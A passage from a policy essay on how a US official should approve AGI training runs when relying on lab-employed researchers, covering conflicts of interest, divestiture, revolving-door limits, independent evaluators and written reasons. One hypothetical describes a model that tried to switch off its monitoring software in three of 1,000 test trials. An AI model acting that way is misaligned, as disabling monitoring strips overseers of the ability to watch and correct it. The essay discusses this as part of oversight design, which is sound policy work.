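He could avoid that by granting waivers, but this would weaken the law in exactly the cases Congress wrote it for. An agency that expects to approve releases needs some evaluators who own no lab shares before the first application arrives.

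### Accepting a known risk

Suppose the tests show that a model tried to switch off its monitoring software in three of 1,000 trials. At one million tasks a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 attempts. Because the sample contains so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be almost three times as high, or nearly 9,000 a day. The researcher thinks other safeguards would stop nearly all of them, and writes that the remaining risk is "acceptable".

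That word combines a technical estimate with a political choice. She is better placed than the Secretary to estimate how many attempts would succeed, but she has no special authority on how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product or a lead over China. Setting that limit looks like a final policy decision, which the rules on section 3109 appointments would bar her from making.

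Experts have made this kind of choice before. Some Manhattan Project physicists wondered early on whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, told the writer Pearl Buck years later that he would have stopped work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did some of the calculations, objected that they had shown ignition to be impossible, so Compton may never have used this threshold. If he did, a university physicist decided how much risk of destroying the world was tolerable.

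A better draft would give the Secretary the estimated number of successful attempts, the range of expert opinion and the benefits of going ahead. He could then make the decision without understanding the test software. His signature would mean more than it did on the training run, where almost everything depended on a forecast he could not assess.

### The argument that lab staff would really decide

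The Secretary's freedom to refuse a draft is of little use if he cannot judge its technical content. He could reject a draft that looked badly written or politically awkward, but he would not notice a mistaken assumption about how a larger model behaves. CAISSI's small budget and repeated changes of director suggest that the expertise to catch such mistakes is in short supply. This also makes it harder for him to dismiss the researcher, since he would have nobody to replace her.

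A lab employee in a government post would still have a conflict of interest from her shares and her job, even if she stayed out of her own lab's applications. She could help design the tests that every lab must pass, and small technical choices might suit her lab's methods better than a rival's. Section 208 could cover that work too, but an ethics lawyer would struggle to see the bias. She would also know that her future managers might read whatever she wrote.

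The lack of competing advice may do more harm than financial conflicts of interest. Specialists disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is, and a single adviser can make a disputed judgment look like a settled fact. Two honest researchers might give the Secretary opposite recommendations on the same training run. If the Secretary hears from only one, whoever hired that researcher has already made much of the decision.

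This problem has occurred in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees carry out some certification work on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The agency had its own experts, but too few of them were involved in the relevant part of the work.

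### The argument that the decision would still be the government's

A defender of the arrangement could point out that the researcher takes an oath, can go to prison for working on her own lab's application, and must follow the lawful instructions of the Secretary, who can dismiss her at any time. Her emails are federal records, so investigators, courts and sometimes journalists can obtain them. None of this applies in the same way to a lab employee who sends the government a report from her company's office.

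These controls have gaps. Prosecutions under section 208 are rare. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets, classified material and some internal advice, which could cover most of a file on a new model. But the researcher would not know whether investigators would later obtain her emails, and that uncertainty may deter many people from acting dishonestly.

Lab staff do not necessarily agree with their employers or want weak rules. AI researchers have issued some of the most prominent warnings about the technology. The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both called for federal limits that Trump opposes. A lab researcher might well recommend refusing a training run that a politically loyal official wanted to approve. Critics who object to her influence should object in that case too, since the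 public did not elect her.

Officials also routinely sign decisions they could not have worked out themselves. A health secretary doesn't have to understand a drug's chemistry before approving a policy on it. A permanent staff with several reviewers, settled methods and no stake in the result makes such decisions credible. The Secretary in the worked case has none of these, but he could still set the standard in advance, such as the highest risk he will accept, so that the researcher would be applying the Secretary's policy.

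If the Secretary could not borrow a researcher from a lab, he would probably rely on the applicant's own tests or on an auditor paid by the applicant, and either would give him less protection than a federal employee under oath. That is a good reason to hire the researcher, but it doesn't justify letting her be the only person who reads the results.

### A statutory office

Congress could give the power to approve AGI projects to a permanent office with a Senate-confirmed head. Representative Lori Trahan criticised the Force for lacking a lasting strategy with congressional backing, according to Hindustan Times. A statute would settle who may give approval, what standard applies and how someone can challenge the decision. It would also stop a President from giving the task to an informal adviser.

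The drawbacks include delay and rigidity. Congress might take years to agree, and a threshold based on the computing power used in training could soon be out of date if labs found ways to build dangerous models with less. Trump has so far ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

A statutory office would not by itself have changed the worked case, in which a confirmed official already had clear power from Congress. The office would make the Secretary responsible for the approval but give him no better way to judge it.

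### Selling or giving up shares

A rule against holding lab shares would remove the most obvious conflict, but the researcher cannot sell shares she has not yet received, so she would have to forfeit $3 million for a 120-day post. SGEs who can sell their shares are also taxed less favorably than regular employees. Section 1043 of the tax code lets regular employees postpone capital gains tax when the government tells them to sell an investment and they reinvest in approved assets, but it excludes SGEs.

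The government could compensate researchers for what they gave up. Paying ten people $3 million each would cost $30 million, or three years of CAISI's present budget. That is a lot for CAISI but very little for a federal government that expected AGI to transform the economy. Taxpayers might still object to compensating rich engineers, and it would be hard to agree on the value of shares in a private lab.

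A lab could pay an employee before she joins the government. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed Boeing to make large severance payments to five employees who were leaving for government jobs, because they received the money before they became federal employees. If such a payment is over $10,000 and outside the company's usual practice, Office of Government Ethics rules generally require the employee to recuse herself for two years from matters in which her former employer is a party. The lab would lose much of the direct benefit, but she might still be grateful for the money.

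### Limits on returning to a lab

Divestiture does little to remove a lab employee's conflict of interest if she expects to return to the lab after her government post. Current law mostly limits what former officials may say to the government on someone else's behalf, and seldom stops them from taking a job. One exception is that a senior bank examiner who had continuing responsibility for a particular bank generally may not work for it for one year after leaving the agency. Clayton has suggested finance as a model for AI, citing the risk models that the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission use. He could also borrow the examiner rule for officials who oversee AI labs.

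Barring the researcher from every lab would be much harsher. So few companies build advanced models that she would effectively have to leave her profession for a year after four months of public service. Barring her only from labs whose applications she had handled would be fairer, but would not help if her own lab held her job open. The agency could therefore require her to resign before starting and wait a year before returning.

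Some of the best candidates would refuse those terms. The Pentagon reported that contact restrictions caused the same problem in its exchange program with companies, before Congress removed the restrictions in 2025. An agency might have to accept fewer recruits from labs and pay more for academics, retired engineers or people willing to make a career in government.

### Independent government evaluators

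A permanent team of evaluators could repeat the researcher's tests, challenge her forecast and tell the Secretary where specialists disagreed. Raising CAISSI's budget to the British level would cost roughly $70 million more a year. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

To be independent, the team would need not only money but also access to the labs' unreleased models and enough computing power to test them. Evaluators would keep leaving for better-paid work at companies, and some might adjust their findings to please future employers, as the research on patent examiners suggests. If the team belonged to the White House, its members might worry more about pleasing the President. A fixed term for its director and a duty to publish findings would help with that, though some details would have to stay secret.

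Until such a team exists, a cheap and quick option would be for the Secretary to ask a second researcher, from a university or a different lab, to criticise the draft. But a lab would worry about a rival's employee seeing its secrets, and even competing labs may both want a low standard. An academic with no lab income would avoid both problems, if the Secretary could find one who knew the latest models well enough.

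After the 737 MAX crashes killed hundreds of people, Congress kept the system of delegating FAA work to manufacturers, evidently because it concluded that the agency could not do without company engineers. But the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who do this work, prohibited companies from interfering with them, and strengthened the agency's own oversight.

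### Written reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to state brief grounds when it denies an application, but not when it approves one. Congress could require the Secretary to explain in writing why he approved a run, what evidence against it he considered and how much risk he accepted. The explanation could also name everyone who wrote the recommendation and list their outside employers and shares.

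The researcher might write the reasons too. To prevent this, the Secretary could question her in front of someone who doesn't answer to her and attach a record of his questions. He can ask what result would have changed her mind, or which expert would disagree with her and why, without understanding every page of the report.

Writing out the reasons for a decision takes time, and labs would object to waiting. If a lab's idle computers cost it $5 million a day, a two-week review would cost $70 million. But the lab could avoid most of that by applying while it was still preparing the run, and the Secretary could shorten the review in a real emergency if he recorded what the emergency was. When the reasons contained secrets that a rival company or a foreign government could use, the agency could publish a summary and give the full version to a court or a congressional committee.
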